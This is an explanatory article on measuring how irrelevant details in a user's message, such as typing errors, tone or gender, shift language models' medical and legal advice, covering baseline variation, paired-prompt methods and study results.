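# How irrelevant details about the user change language models' medical and legal answers

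## How the effect of a user's wording or identity is measured

Large language models answer many medical and legal questions from the public, and their advice can change with details of a message that are irrelevant to the problem. Suppose two patients have had the same stomach pain and mild fever since the previous evening. One describes the symptoms in plain prose, while the other gives the same facts with several typing errors and a row of exclamation marks. The model might advise the first patient to see a doctor that day and the second to rest at home.

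A language model may give different answers to the same message sent twice. If two patients ask the same question, one with typing errors and one without, and receive different advice, that single pair of answers cannot show that the errors caused the difference. Researchers therefore have to measure first how often a model changes its answer when the message stays the same, and then how much more often it does so when they add a cue. A cue is a feature that reveals or suggests something about the user, such as a typing error, a name or an anxious tone.

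### Why the same question can get different answers

A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every possible next token, and the software picks one at random according to those probabilities, a process called sampling. If "yes" has a probability of 70% and "no" has 30%, about three in ten runs of an identical question will end in "no". A setting called temperature controls how strongly sampling favours likely tokens. At temperature 0 the software always picks the most likely token, so the answer should be the same every time.

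In practice, a model often gives different answers to the same prompt, even when it is set to always choose the most likely token. The AI company Thinking Machines, in *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, traced the cause to the load on the server. A server processes many users' requests together, and the number of requests affects the order in which the hardware adds up numbers. Because computers round as they add, a different order can give a slightly different sum, which is enough to change which of two nearly tied tokens the model chooses. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, found the problem especially pronounced in reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. A rounding difference in an early step can change all the later ones.

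A model's baseline variation, which some papers call the "noise floor", is how often its answer changes when the same prompt is repeated. This variation can affect the substance of the advice. In *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions*, Blair-Stanek and Van Durme (2025) gave 500 questions from real court cases to models including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Gemini 1.5. Even at temperature 0, the models sometimes changed their answer about which party should win when asked the same question again.

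In *Instability Floors*, Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues (2026) tested a clinical agent, a program in which a model makes a series of decisions about a patient. They ran it ten times on each of 16 vignettes (short written cases used as test questions). With a model labelled Claude Haiku 4.5, two runs of the same vignette disagreed on a given decision 8.7% of the time. The figure was 2.2% for moving the patient to intensive care and 17.9% for advising caution with controlled drugs, a decision for which the prompt gave no criteria. All ten runs agreed in 75 of the 96 combinations of vignette and decision, and most of the disagreement came from a few borderline decisions.

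How often a model's answers vary between repeated runs has to be measured for each new model. Across six models, the overall rate ranged from 2.5% to 23.7%, and the lowest and highest rates came from the two smallest models, Qwen3 4B and Phi-3 Mini, which are nearly the same size. The rate also depends on the settings. Temperature 0 eliminated the variation in three of four models that the researchers ran on their own computer, but gpt-oss-20b, which they reached through a commercial service, still gave different answers in 2.3% of comparisons. Some models vary too much to test. *Counterfactual Auditing of Bias in Open-Source Large Language Models for Clinical Triage* (2026) excluded MedGemma-4B-PT because its predictions were fully consistent across repeated runs in under 4% of cases.

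### Paired prompts

The standard way to measure a cue's effect is to write two versions of a question that differ only in that cue. This design comes from research on discrimination in hiring. Early audit studies sent pairs of actors, one from a minority and one white, to apply for the same jobs. The researchers matched the actors on height, dress and manner, but critics objected that two people always differ in other ways, and that actors who know a study's purpose may act differently because of it.

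In *Are Emily and Greg More Employable Than Lakisha and Jamal?*, Bertrand and Mullainathan (2004) sent nearly 5,000 invented résumés in reply to more than 1,300 job advertisements in Boston and Chicago. They randomly assigned each résumé a typically white or typically African-American name. Résumés with white names received about one callback for every 10 sent, and those with African-American names about one for every 15. Because the names were assigned at random, the quality of the résumés could not explain the gap. Bertrand and Mullainathan chose the names from birth records, asked passers-by in Chicago which race each one suggested, and dropped names such as Maurice and Jerome that were racially distinctive in the records but not to the public.

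A language model is in some ways easier to test than an employer. An employer who received the same résumé under two names would probably notice, so the hiring study had to compare averages over thousands of applications. Requests to a model can be run with no shared memory, so researchers can submit both versions of the same case. They can also submit one version twice to measure the baseline variation, which is how much the answers differ when the input stays the same.

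The simplest cue is an explicit label. Young and Matthews (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?*, gave models an emergency case that began with a line such as "a 38-year-old Black woman" and changed only the race and sex in that line. In a second version, they replaced the label with a name that suggested the patient's race and sex, using two names for each group. Google's Gemma 3 12B seemed to rate the pain of every other group slightly higher than that of white men, but nearly all of this difference came from one of the two white male names. On a ten-point scale, the model rated the other patients' pain 0.13 points higher than Greg Baker's but only 0.01 points higher than Todd Walsh's. If Greg Baker had been the only white male name, the effect of his name would have looked like an effect of race.

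Other cues come from how a person writes. Studies of dialect compare African American Vernacular English with standard American English. To vary tone, *The MedPerturb Dataset* (Gourabathina, Hao and colleagues, 2025) used Llama 3 8B to rewrite patients' messages, adding either hedges such as "kind of" and "maybe" or exclamations and intensifiers such as "wow" and "really". A simple script can vary spelling and layout by inserting typing errors and extra spaces or putting the whole message in capitals.

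The cue can also be an earlier conversation. Kearney, Binns and Gal (2025), in *Language Models Change Facts Based on the Way You Talk*, took 8,011 real conversations between 1,396 people and various chatbots and added a medical or legal question to the end of each. The question was the same for everyone, so any consistent difference between the answers given to women and men, for example, had to come from what they had written before. This is close to ordinary use, but the comparisons are no longer strictly paired, because two people's conversations differ in subject as well as style.

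Adding an explicit label, such as the user's race, changes only one detail of a prompt. But few users tell a chatbot their race, and a model trained to be careful about race may react to the word itself. *One Persona, Many Cues, Different Results* (2026) notes that names and conversation history are more often available to a model in real use. These cues also hint at other traits, such as age, class or education. In *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias*, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) found that different cues for the same group can lead to conflicting conclusions.

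### Three rates

To count changes, researchers need answers they can compare. Medical studies often reduce the advice to yes-or-no questions: whether the patient should manage the problem at home, whether they should come to a clinic, and whether they need a test, referral or other resource. Each answer then points towards care or away from it; a "yes" to managing at home points away. *The Medium is the Message* (Gourabathina, Gerych and colleagues, 2025) defines three rates for such answers.

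The shift rate is the share of cases in which the recommendation changes, in either direction, after the cue changes. The reduced-care rate counts only the changes from care to no care. The reduced-care error rate counts only those changes in cases where clinicians judged care necessary.

Let Bᵢ be the recommendation for case i in the original wording, Cᵢ the recommendation after the cue is changed, and Vᵢ the clinicians' judgement. Clinicians have judged m of the n cases. The expression 1(…) equals 1 if the statement inside it is true and 0 if it is false.

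Shift rate = (1/n) × Σ 1(Bᵢ ≠ Cᵢ)

Reduced-care rate = (1/n) × Σ 1(Bᵢ = care and Cᵢ = no care)

Reduced-care error rate = (1/m) × Σ 1(Bᵢ = care and Cᵢ = no care and Vᵢ = care)

The first two sums run over all n cases, and the last over the m cases with a clinician's judgement.

To isolate the effect of the cue, researchers need to compute each of these numbers again with a fresh run of the original prompt in place of Cᵢ, then subtract the second result from the first. A model that ignored the cue would still have a shift rate equal to its baseline variation. Its reduced-care rate would be about half that, because two runs of the same prompt are interchangeable and random changes should go in each direction equally often. It would also make some reduced-care errors.

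### A worked example

In a hypothetical test, clinicians have judged 100 invented cases. Researchers run each prompt twice unchanged, then once more in an anxious tone. The example assumes that answers to an identical prompt vary by the same amount in either tone.

| Out of 100 cases | Same prompt again | Tone altered | Excess |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendation changes | 6 | 14 | 8 |
| Change towards care | 3 | 7 | 4 |
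| Change away from care | 3 | 7 | 4 |
| Change away from care that clinicians judged necessary | 1 | 3 | 2 |

The raw shift rate is 14%, but 6 points of that would have appeared anyway, so the excess is 8 points. With only 100 cases, the 95% confidence interval for the excess runs from about 0 to 16 points if the two counts are independent.

The changes also cancel out. If the model recommended care to 60 patients in the original wording, it would also recommend care to 60 in the anxious tone, because seven patients lost the recommendation and seven others gained it. A study that compared only the totals would find no effect of tone. But the model is sensitive to tone, since its advice changed more than twice as often as when the original wording was rerun.

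Checking whether answers shift mostly in one direction requires a separate test. If the tone doesn't favor either direction, each changed case is equally likely to move either way, so about seven of 14 would be expected to move each way. A split of 13 to one, in either direction, would happen by chance in only about two of every thousand studies. McNemar's test, which Bellibatlu and colleagues recommend, is based on this reasoning. When *Counterfactual Auditing of Bias in Open-Source Large Language Models for Clinical Triage* added demographic details to cases, MedGemma-27B-IT moved 31% of them to a less urgent level and only 9% to a more urgent one.

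An excess near zero is weaker evidence than it looks. Bellibatlu and colleagues showed this with a short derivation, which a single borderline case can illustrate. Suppose that the model recommends a clinic visit in 50% of runs when the tone is plain and in 60% when it is anxious. Two runs in the plain tone disagree 50% of the time (2 × 0.5 × 0.5) and two in the anxious tone 48% of the time (2 × 0.6 × 0.4), an average of 49%. One run in each tone disagree 50% of the time (0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.6). A shift of ten points in the probability has raised the rate of disagreement by a single point. In general,

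expected rate of change = average baseline variation in the two versions + δ²

where δ is the difference that the cue makes to the probability of the recommendation. The square of a small number is very small, so a modest effect hardly shows. If the researchers had measured the baseline in the plain tone only, as many would to save money, they would have found no excess at all.

Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026), in *Compared to What?*, found an effect of this kind outside medicine. They asked Qwen3-32B whether short biographies described a professor or a nurse, then swapped the person's gender. Changing a man to a woman lowered the odds of "professor" by about two fifths on average. Yet the swap changed the model's final answer only 0.7 percentage points more often than a harmless rewording did, because the model usually gave one occupation such a high probability that the shift couldn't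 change the answer.

Yang and colleagues argue that rerunning the identical prompt is not a sufficient baseline, and that harmless rewording is needed as a second one, because changing a cue also changes the text and models react to text changes in general. When the researchers swapped the patient's gender in 919 medical exam questions, DeepSeek-R1 changed its answer in 14.9% of them. When they paraphrased one sentence without changing the gender, it changed its answer in 14.1%, a difference well within chance. In a separate test of two Llama 3.1 models, changing the cue had a larger effect than repeated sampling in 14 of 24 combinations of cue, question and model. In 12 of those 14, the effect was not significantly larger than that of a paraphrase.

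The paraphrase has to alter about as much text as the cue does. On the question of managing at home, the smaller Llama model changed 6% of its answers when a paraphrase altered 5% of the text and 14% when it altered 60%. Yang and colleagues also caution that no rewording of a patient's message is certain to preserve its meaning, and that a paraphrase that makes the patient sound less reliable makes this baseline too high. A rerun shows whether the edit changed the advice at all, but a paraphrase is needed to show whether the model reacts to gender or tone in particular.

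### Random variation, sensitivity, group difference and harmful error

These four findings need separate evidence, and a model can show any one of them without showing the next. Reports about biased chatbots often treat them as a single finding.

A model's answers can vary at random even when the patient's race or sex has no effect on them, and this variation can be mistaken for bias unless the same prompt is also rerun for comparison. Young and Matthews tested 17 models, including GPT-4.1 mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, in 24 configurations. Changing the patient's race or sex altered the answers about as often as rerunning the same prompt did, with a median excess of half a percentage point.

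A model is sensitive to a cue if its advice changes more often than the baseline would predict. A group difference is an average difference, in a consistent direction, between the answers to two groups of users. Kearney and colleagues measure the two separately, first counting the questions on which a model answers two groups differently and then testing whether the differences go in the same direction across all the questions. A model that sent women to the doctor more often than men for back pain and less often for headaches could have a high count but score close to zero on the overall test.

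A cue that consistently shifts a model's answers in one direction may still produce little difference between groups, because the difference also depends on how often each group uses the cue. Suppose typing errors make a model 10 percentage points less likely to recommend a clinic visit. If 30% of one group's messages contain such errors and 10% of another's do, the gap between the groups is 2 points. If both groups make errors equally often, there is no gap, even though the errors still make the model less likely to recommend a visit.

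A group difference can be too small to harm anyone. In Young and Matthews' study, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash rated Black men's pain about 0.15 points higher than white men's, and the difference remained significant after statistical correction within that model. A change on that scale has to be about two points to matter clinically. To call a difference in advice a harmful error, researchers also need to know what the right advice was, and clinicians often disagree about that. In the MedPerturb study by Gourabathina and colleagues, medical students answered the same yes-or-no questions as the models, and their agreement was between 0.2 and 0.4 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. A reduced-care error is therefore a departure from a clinical judgement, and no study of written cases can show that a patient came to harm.

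A model can make harmful errors even if its answers don't vary between runs, change with a name or typing error, or differ between groups. For example, a model that told every patient with chest pain to stay at home would pass every test that only compares paired prompts, because its advice would always be the same.

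## When a detail about the user is irrelevant to the answer

A paired test can show that a model's advice changed when the patient's sex or tone changed, but not that the advice should have stayed the same. Changing "female" to "male" in a question about a sore throat should make no difference. The same change in a question about lower abdominal pain rules out an ectopic pregnancy, in which an embryo grows outside the womb and can cause fatal bleeding. Researchers therefore have to show that a detail was irrelevant to the question before they count a change in advice as an error.

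### Evidence, consequences and wording

Whether a detail about the user is relevant depends on the question and the answer the user needs. A detail can matter to an answer in three ways.

A detail about the user can be evidence about the facts, as when a patient's age changes the probability that chest pain comes from the heart. It can also change the consequences of acting on the answer. Two patients may have the same infection, but the usual penicillin could kill the one who is allergic to it. Or the detail can affect only how the answer should be worded. A nurse may want more technical language than a teenager, but both should get the same recommendation.

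The expected harm of a piece of advice depends on both the evidence and the consequences. Let *a* be the advice, *d* the detail, *x* the rest of the message, and *f* a possible state of the facts, such as appendicitis or indigestion.

Expected harm of *a* = Σ P(*f* | *x*, *d*) × H(*a*, *f*, *d*)

The sum is over all possible facts *f*. P is the probability of *f* given the message, and H is the harm if the user acts on *a* when *f* is true. A detail about the user can change P by being evidence about the facts, or H by changing the consequences of the advice. An irrelevant cue changes neither, so the best advice is the same with or without it.

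A relevant detail doesn't always call for different advice. Crushing chest pain is more likely to be a heart attack in a man of 60 than in a woman of 30, but both should call an ambulance. The advice should change only if the detail shifts the expected harm enough to make other advice better.

Relevance also depends on what the user has already said. A patient's sex matters in diagnosing abdominal pain partly because of possible pregnancy, so it matters less once the patient mentions a hysterectomy.

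Differences in wording are usually harmless. Liu, Ke and colleagues (2025), in *Gender Bias in Large Language Models for Healthcare*, accept that a model might adapt its style to keep users of a mental health service engaged, but object when the diagnosis varies too. Simplifying a reply can also change the advice, for example if the model leaves out the warning signs that should send the patient to hospital.

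### Hard cases

In *The Medium is the Message*, Gourabathina and colleagues edited a patient's message about a rash, changing the patient from a 51-year-old woman to a man. The patient had started two immunotherapy drugs for melanoma a month earlier. Rashes are a common side effect of these drugs in both sexes, so the advice should be the same. But sex is relevant to some rashes. For example, a rash that spreads across the cheeks and comes with joint pain suggests lupus, which is about nine times as common in women as in men.

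Whether a detail is irrelevant also depends on what the answer is about. Another message in the same study came from a 21-year-old woman who had a first seizure and, less than three weeks later, a first migraine. Whether she should see a doctor does not depend on her sex, but the choice of drug might, because the epilepsy drug valproate can cause serious birth defects. The researchers did not score the choice of drug, but if they had, they could not have expected the same answer for a man.

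Spelling is normally irrelevant to a medical question, but a sudden loss of the ability to write or find words can be a sign of stroke. Delirium, a sudden state of confusion often caused by an infection or a drug, can also disrupt writing. Someone who wrote fluently an hour ago and now writes nonsense may need an ambulance, whereas habitual misspelling is not a sign of illness. A model can detect such a change only if it has the person's earlier messages. The type of error also matters. Gourabathina and colleagues used a script that inserted or replaced letters at 3% of positions, which produced words such as "feWw" and "somekthing". These look like typing slips, and wrong or meaningless words in neatly typed sentences would be more worrying.

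Anxiety can be a symptom. The woman who had the seizure wrote that she woke from it with intense anxiety and cried for no reason. Fear and crying can follow a seizure, so a model should take them into account. But the "Oh god" that the researchers added to the message about the rash gave no information about the rash. An anxious tone is harder to dismiss when the patient might be having a heart attack or a severe allergic reaction, since both can cause a sudden feeling of doom.

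Words that researchers add to change a message's tone can also change the symptoms it describes. In *Sense and Sensitivity*, Gourabathina, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used GPT-4o to make patients' messages sound uncertain by adding phrases such as "a bit" and "a little". They meant to keep the clinical facts the same, but "a little pain" suggests milder pain rather than less confidence about it, so a model may be right to answer differently.

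Homelessness may not change the diagnosis, but it affects whether the patient can follow the advice. A homeless person with flu can't follow advice to rest at home, keep warm and drink plenty of fluids. *HealMed* (2026), a multilingual test of medical answers, counts advice as faulty if it is clearly unsafe or inapplicable for patients because of factors such as pregnancy, disability, geography or socioeconomic context. By that standard, giving identical advice to a housed and a homeless patient could be an error. Homelessness is a reason to suggest somewhere else to recover, but not to doubt that the patient is in pain.

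The user's state of residence often helps determine the answer to a legal question, because US states have different laws on rent, employment and much else. Kearney and colleagues therefore wrote a city and state into each legal question, such as whether a landlord in Seattle may raise the rent without notice, so each question stated the same location for every user. But the earlier conversations came from people in many parts of the world, and some may have suggested that the user lived somewhere else.

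Whether a user's immigration status is relevant depends on the question. It can determine whether someone qualifies for a government benefit. In a criminal case, a guilty plea that results in a small fine for a citizen might lead to a non-citizen's deportation, and the US Supreme Court ruled in 2010 that defence lawyers must tell non-citizen clients about that risk. Immigration status is irrelevant to a question about returning a faulty kettle. Even where status matters, a name or dialect is poor evidence of it. When users don't state their status, a model can give them all the same warning that non-citizens should speak to an immigration lawyer before pleading guilty.

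### How researchers try to guarantee irrelevance

The simplest safeguard is to remove cases in which sex obviously matters. For *The Medium is the Message*, Gourabathina and colleagues cut a set of cancer cases from 100 to 61 and a set of Reddit posts from 175 to 147. In *Sense and Sensitivity*, they used an automatic search to exclude any case containing a word from six categories, including pregnancy, sex-specific organs and hormones.

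A word list can miss cases where the patient's sex matters and remove cases where it doesn't. "Abdominal pain" is not on the list, although sex affects its possible causes. "Thyroid" and "ultrasound" are on it, although many cases that mention them have nothing to do with sex. One of the paper's sample cases is a 19-year-old woman with fatigue and a haemoglobin level of 11 grams per decilitre, and the text as printed contains none of the listed words. Doctors usually diagnose anaemia below 12 in women and below 13 in men, so the same result is further from normal in a man. Heavy periods are also a common cause of anaemia in young women, so a doctor might look harder for hidden bleeding in a man. In this case another blood test points to an inherited disorder, so the diagnosis is the same for either sex, but without that test the patient's sex could reasonably affect what to do next.

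Researchers can instead write new cases in which sex should not matter. In *Evaluating the Presence of Sex Bias in Clinical Reasoning*, Tsintsiper, Wong and colleagues (2026) wrote 50 vignettes across 44 specialties. Using textbooks and guidelines, they confirmed that the first steps towards a diagnosis would be the same for both sexes given identical findings. They then asked models to list five possible diagnoses in order of likelihood. That order could properly differ by sex, because two diseases may call for the same first tests even though one is more common in women.

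Adding a demographic label to an existing question takes less work but can make the question contradict itself. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) put a sex and one of three racial or ethnic labels in front of each question. If the question did not open with an age, the code added an age of 45, so a case about a newborn could begin with a 45-year-old. The paper calls this a stress test, not a clean causal experiment, because a model may be reacting to the contradiction.

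A doctor can also vet the questions, as one did for Kearney and colleagues, checking that the need for medical attention did not depend on the user's demographic characteristics. One doctor's judgement is disputable, especially about age, one of the characteristics they studied. For example, one question asks whether to see a doctor about a headache that has lasted two days. That headache is arguably a stronger reason to see a doctor at 70 than at 25, because a new headache in people over 50 can be a sign of giant cell arteritis, an inflammation of the arteries that can cause blindness and is very rare in younger adults.

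When researchers rewrite a whole case, they have to check that the new version keeps the same facts. Singh, Deka and Chennareddy (2026), in *Same Illness, Different Voice*, had a Gemini model retell 1,000 medical exam cases in three voices: a clinician, a patient under financial strain, and a patient who talks about family and tradition and uses bodily metaphors. A separate model checked whether each retelling included every original fact, and the researchers regenerated any that failed. Three physicians then rated 300 retellings and found no omitted or altered facts.

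An audit of this kind finds missing facts more easily than added ones. The patients' versions were more than twice as long as the clinical versions. Depending on which model did the counting, 79% to 94% of them contained at least one new detail that could affect the diagnosis or treatment, such as a home remedy. Only about half stated the patient's age as a number, while nearly all the clinical versions did. Singh and colleagues caution that the retellings differ in content as well as voice. Models were on average 9.6 percentage points less accurate on the patients' versions, and the gap was still 6.5 points in the 106 cases where both patients' versions gave the age and added no more than one relevant detail each.

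One of their cases shows models treating a choice of words as evidence. The clinical version of a dementia case said that the patient had no hallucinations, while the patient's version said "I do not see phantoms or spirits that are not there". Most of the models correctly diagnosed Pick's disease from the clinical version, but 8 of 11 chose Lewy body dementia for the patient's version. Visual hallucinations are a typical symptom of Lewy body dementia, but the patient denied having them in both versions.

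#### Using doctors' own advice as the test

For *Sense and Sensitivity*, Gourabathina and colleagues recruited ten physicians, had three of them review each version of a case, and used the majority view. No physician saw two versions of the same case. The researchers then repeated their analysis using only the cases in which the majority gave the same advice before and after the rewrite, on the argument that a model's advice shouldn't change if the doctors' advice doesn't.

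This standard is practical, but Gourabathina and colleagues acknowledge that it doesn't prove the two versions are equivalent. A rewrite might make a serious illness more likely, but not by enough to change a yes-or-no answer. Doctors can also share a bias, in which case their advice would stay the same when it should change.

Three votes are also a noisy measure. Suppose that each doctor independently has a 70% chance of recommending a clinic visit. The majority of a panel of three will recommend one 78% of the time, and two such panels will disagree in 34% of cases, so the filter would drop about a third of cases even if the rewrite changed nothing. If the rewrite instead contains a relevant detail that raises each doctor's chance to 90%, the second panel will recommend a visit 97% of the time, and the two panels will agree in 77% of cases. In this example, the filter keeps more of the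 cases where the rewrite mattered than of those where it did not (66%).

The filter also makes doctors look consistent, because it removes every case in which their majority answer changed. Their accuracy changed by only 0.8 percentage points on average in the remaining cases, which is weak evidence of how doctors respond to tone or gender in general. The models' accuracy fell by up to 14 points, and this result is more informative because the researchers did not select cases on which the models were stable.

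### Do models know when gender matters?

A model could in principle judge for itself which details are relevant. Liu and colleagues tested whether six models do this consistently, using 117 cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*'s Image Challenge, a quiz in which readers choose one of five diagnoses. The models were Gemma 2 2B, Phi-4-mini, Llama 3.1 8B, o3-mini, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. They received expert-confirmed written descriptions in place of the images.

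The researchers told each model to act as a female doctor, a male doctor or a doctor of unspecified gender. In one prompt, they asked for a diagnosis and whether the patient's gender was relevant to it. In another, they asked for a diagnosis and whether the patient's gender was necessary for it. The gender assigned to the model should not affect the diagnosis or the answer about the patient's gender.

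| Model | Judgement | Same answer under all three assigned genders |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | Gender is relevant | Over 90% of cases |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gender is relevant | 81.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Gender is relevant | 59.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Gender is necessary | 78.6% |

Diagnoses were more stable, with consistency above 90% for every model. But Liu and colleagues counted a case as consistent if all three diagnoses were right or all three were wrong, so three different wrong answers would count. They also did not adjust the consistency rates for baseline variation. Random variation would not easily explain why Llama 3.1 8B called the patient's gender relevant, and also necessary, significantly more often when answering as a male doctor than as a female one.

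Some answers were illogical. If a diagnosis can't be made without knowing the patient's gender, gender must be relevant to it, so a model should never call gender necessary more often than relevant. Yet in infectious disease cases, when the doctor role had no assigned gender, GPT-4.1 called the patient's gender relevant in 20% of cases and necessary in 40%. Llama's figures were 40% and 60%. In the role of a male doctor, Llama called the patient's gender relevant in 22.2% of lung cases and necessary in 44.4%.

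These reversals are based on very few cases. Llama showed another in gastroenterology, at 13.3% and 20%, but that specialty had only 15 cases, so those rates represent two cases and three. The infectious disease percentages would fit a group of five cases. Because the two judgements came from separate prompts, a little random variation could produce a reversal.

Liu and colleagues did not ask experts whether gender mattered in each case, so their results show that some models' judgements of relevance are unstable, but not which judgements were right. A model that labels gender irrelevant could also still give a different diagnosis if the patient's gender changed.

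### When the same answer is the wrong answer

A model that ignored every demographic detail would do well on most tests of bias. In *Fairness through Difference Awareness*, Wang, Phan and colleagues (2025) reviewed 37 such tests for language models and found that 32 counted any difference in how a model treated groups as a fault. They suggest one reason is that it is easy to swap one group for another and check whether the output changes. They argue that a fair model must also recognise when groups should be treated differently, an ability they call difference awareness.

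The US military draft applies to men and not to women, so a model that gave both the same answer about registration would be wrong. One test question concerns a clothing shop that forbids employees to cover their heads. The shop may refuse to let a job applicant wear a baseball cap, but US law generally requires it to accommodate a hijab.

Wang and colleagues wrote eight sets of 2,000 multiple-choice questions. The right answer treats two groups differently in half of each set and alike in the other half. Four sets are descriptive, and their answers rest on facts such as the law or employment statistics. The other four are normative, and their answers depend on values, as in questions about whether an occupation should make a greater effort to recruit Black Americans. Someone who rejects those values can reasonably reject the expected answers.

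They score each model on two measures. Let A be the number of questions on which the model correctly distinguishes between the groups, N the number on which it should, and W the number on which it distinguishes between them but should treat them alike.

Difference awareness = A / N

Contextual awareness = A / (A + W)

A model that always answered "no difference" would score 0 on difference awareness. A model that always picked a group, and chose correctly whenever there was a difference, would score a perfect 1 on difference awareness but only 0.5 on contextual awareness, because half of its distinctions would be unjustified.

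The researchers tested ten models from the Llama 3.1, Mistral, Gemma 2, GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 families in late 2024. GPT-4o and Gemma 2 9B scored at least 0.95 on existing fairness tests but rarely above 0.75 on the new ones. More capable models had better contextual awareness but no better difference awareness.

Telling models to be unbiased usually made their difference awareness worse, even on factual questions. For example, a model might correctly answer that women were overrepresented in an occupation but, when told to avoid bias, answer that neither sex was. Prompts that encouraged models to notice differences also led them to distinguish between groups that they should have treated alike. *Do LLMs Really Lack Difference Awareness?* (2026), whose tests include GPT-5.6, reports signs of the same trade-off in a newer method for improving difference awareness.

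The evidence applies only indirectly to personal advice. The questions are about groups in general, not what a particular user should do, and Wang and colleagues did not include medical reasons for treating groups differently. Their questions are still useful for testing models trained to ignore demographic details. *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance* (2026) describes such training and uses 1,819 of the questions as a check. Of these, 698 require equal treatment and 1,121 require a difference, so a model that had simply learned to ignore race and gender would fail most of them.

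## Tone, spelling and layout in patients' messages

A patient who types a question about a rash in capital letters usually has the same rash as one who types it in lower case, and should get the same advice. Much of the evidence on whether models give the same advice comes from a research group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). The group's first study, in 2025, found that changes in tone, spelling and layout made models stop recommending care that patients needed. Its September 2026 study found that models recommend too much care, and that changes in wording often make this worse.

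### Nine alterations to the same message

In *The Medium is the Message*, Gourabathina and colleagues tested GPT-4, Llama-3-70B, Llama-3-8B and the medical model Palmyra-Med. They used 61 cancer cases that GPT-4 invented, each with a short medical record and a question from the patient, and 147 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask doctors health questions.

The researchers made nine altered versions of each message. Two swapped or removed the patient's gender. An "uncertain" version added hedges such as "perhaps" and "I'm not sure", and a "colourful" one added exclamations and intensifiers such as "Oh god" and "really". A script made the other five by turning full stops into exclamation marks, putting the text in capitals or in lower case, inserting typing errors, or adding extra spaces and line breaks. The researchers chose the alterations to imitate particular patients. For example,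 the hedges represent people with health anxiety, and the typing errors and extra spaces represent people with limited English or little experience of computers.

The prompt told each model to act as a primary care physician or an oncologist and to decide whether the information was sufficient. The model then either recommended treatment or asked for more details from the patient's record. From each reply, Llama-3-8B extracted yes-or-no answers on whether the patient should manage at home, whether they should come in for a visit, and whether they should get tests or other resources. The researchers ran every version three times at temperature 0.7.

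The table gives results for the first two decisions, averaged over the four models and both sets of cases. Figures are percentage points above the rate for reruns of the original message. "Errors" are changes away from care that clinicians judged necessary.

| Alteration | Home: any change | Home: away from care | Home: errors | Visit: any change | Visit: away from care | Visit: errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
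| Colourful tone | 12.93 | 6.52 | 5.90 | 5.42 | 3.77 | 3.64 |
| Uncertain tone | 9.78 | 3.01 | 2.27 | 1.84 | 2.36 | 1.95 |
| Gender swapped | 7.82 | 5.15 | 5.07 | 1.73 | 4.07 | 3.29 |
| Gender removed | 7.38 | 3.07 | 3.28 | 2.66 | 3.15 | 2.57 |
| Typing errors | 7.01 | 0.96 | 1.79 | 3.14 | 1.90 | 1.08 |
| Exclamation marks | 6.77 | 3.54 | 3.05 | 2.47 | 3.61 | 1.65 |
| Stray spaces | 6.40 | 3.55 | 3.09 | 0.94 | 3.95 | 2.40 |
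| Lower case | 5.97 | 5.16 | 4.57 | 1.32 | 3.85 | 2.89 |
| Capitals | 5.43 | 3.57 | 2.94 | 2.08 | 2.80 | 1.28 |

Colourful tone had the largest effect on advice about managing at home, followed by uncertain tone. The margin of error is 4.7 percentage points for colourful tone and between 2.4 and 3.9 for the others, so the order of the smaller effects is not reliable. Colourful tone also had the largest effect on advice about tests and referrals, changing it 6.88 points more often than a rerun did. For every other alteration, the difference from a rerun was at most 2.7 points.

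These individual figures are safer to quote than the paper's averages, which do not match them. The nine figures for any change in advice about managing at home average 7.72, but the paper gives 7.31. The figures for tests and referrals average 2.25, but the paper gives 3.20. MIT News' *LLMs factor in unrelated information when recommending medical treatments* described "a 7 to 9 percent increase in self-management suggestions" for all nine alterations. But the paper's figure of about 7 to 9% counts changes in both directions, so many of those patients had lost a suggestion to manage at home.

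Colourful tone also altered more of the text than the other edits. It lengthened the cancer cases by about 15% and the Reddit posts by about 10%, while uncertain tone added only 4 to 6%. The study compared each alteration with a rerun but not with a harmless paraphrase, which Yang and colleagues recommend as a second baseline. Some of the effect of colourful tone may therefore come from the amount of rewriting.

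A further test at temperature 0 is hard to reconcile with the main results. It lists a shift rate of 24% for the unaltered messages, although the researchers assumed these would always get the same answer. On managing at home, swapping the patient's gender added 8.5 percentage points to that rate, colourful tone 1.5 and typing errors 0.8. If these numbers are right, the large effect of tone depends on the temperature setting.

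Llama-3-8B was one of the models tested, and it also wrote the changes of gender and tone and labelled every model's replies. The researchers say they checked the rewrites and labels by hand. Labelling mistakes that occur equally often in every version would largely cancel out in the comparison with reruns. They would matter if emotional messages got more sympathetic replies and Llama-3-8B mislabelled those replies more often. The error rates are also limited because the researchers had clinicians' judgements for only 80% of the cancer cases and 60% of the Reddit posts.

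### Women and men

Most of the alterations changed advice about visits more often for women than for men. The models were also more likely to stop recommending a clinician to women, including women who needed one. Advice about managing at home varied more for men, even between reruns of the unaltered message, but the models wrongly told a larger share of women to stay at home. After the script added stray spaces, the models made about 7% more errors for women than for men. MIT News reported the 7% as if it applied to women's messages in general.

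The women and men in the study had different medical problems, so these comparisons are not paired. A gap could arise because more of the women's cases were borderline, which would make any edit more likely to change the answer.

Gourabathina and colleagues also removed signs of gender from each case and asked each model to guess whether the patient was a man or a woman. They found similar gaps between the two guessed groups. But even the most accurate guesser, Llama-3-8B, was right only 55% of the time, little better than chance, so these gaps are weak evidence about how models treat actual women.

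The guess of a patient's gender may also depend on the case itself. GPT-4 did not advise urgent action, such as a same-day visit, for any of the cancer patients it took for women. It may have given them less urgent advice because it took them for women, or it may have guessed "man" whenever a case looked urgent. The researchers leave this question to later work.

### Diagnosis in simulated conversations

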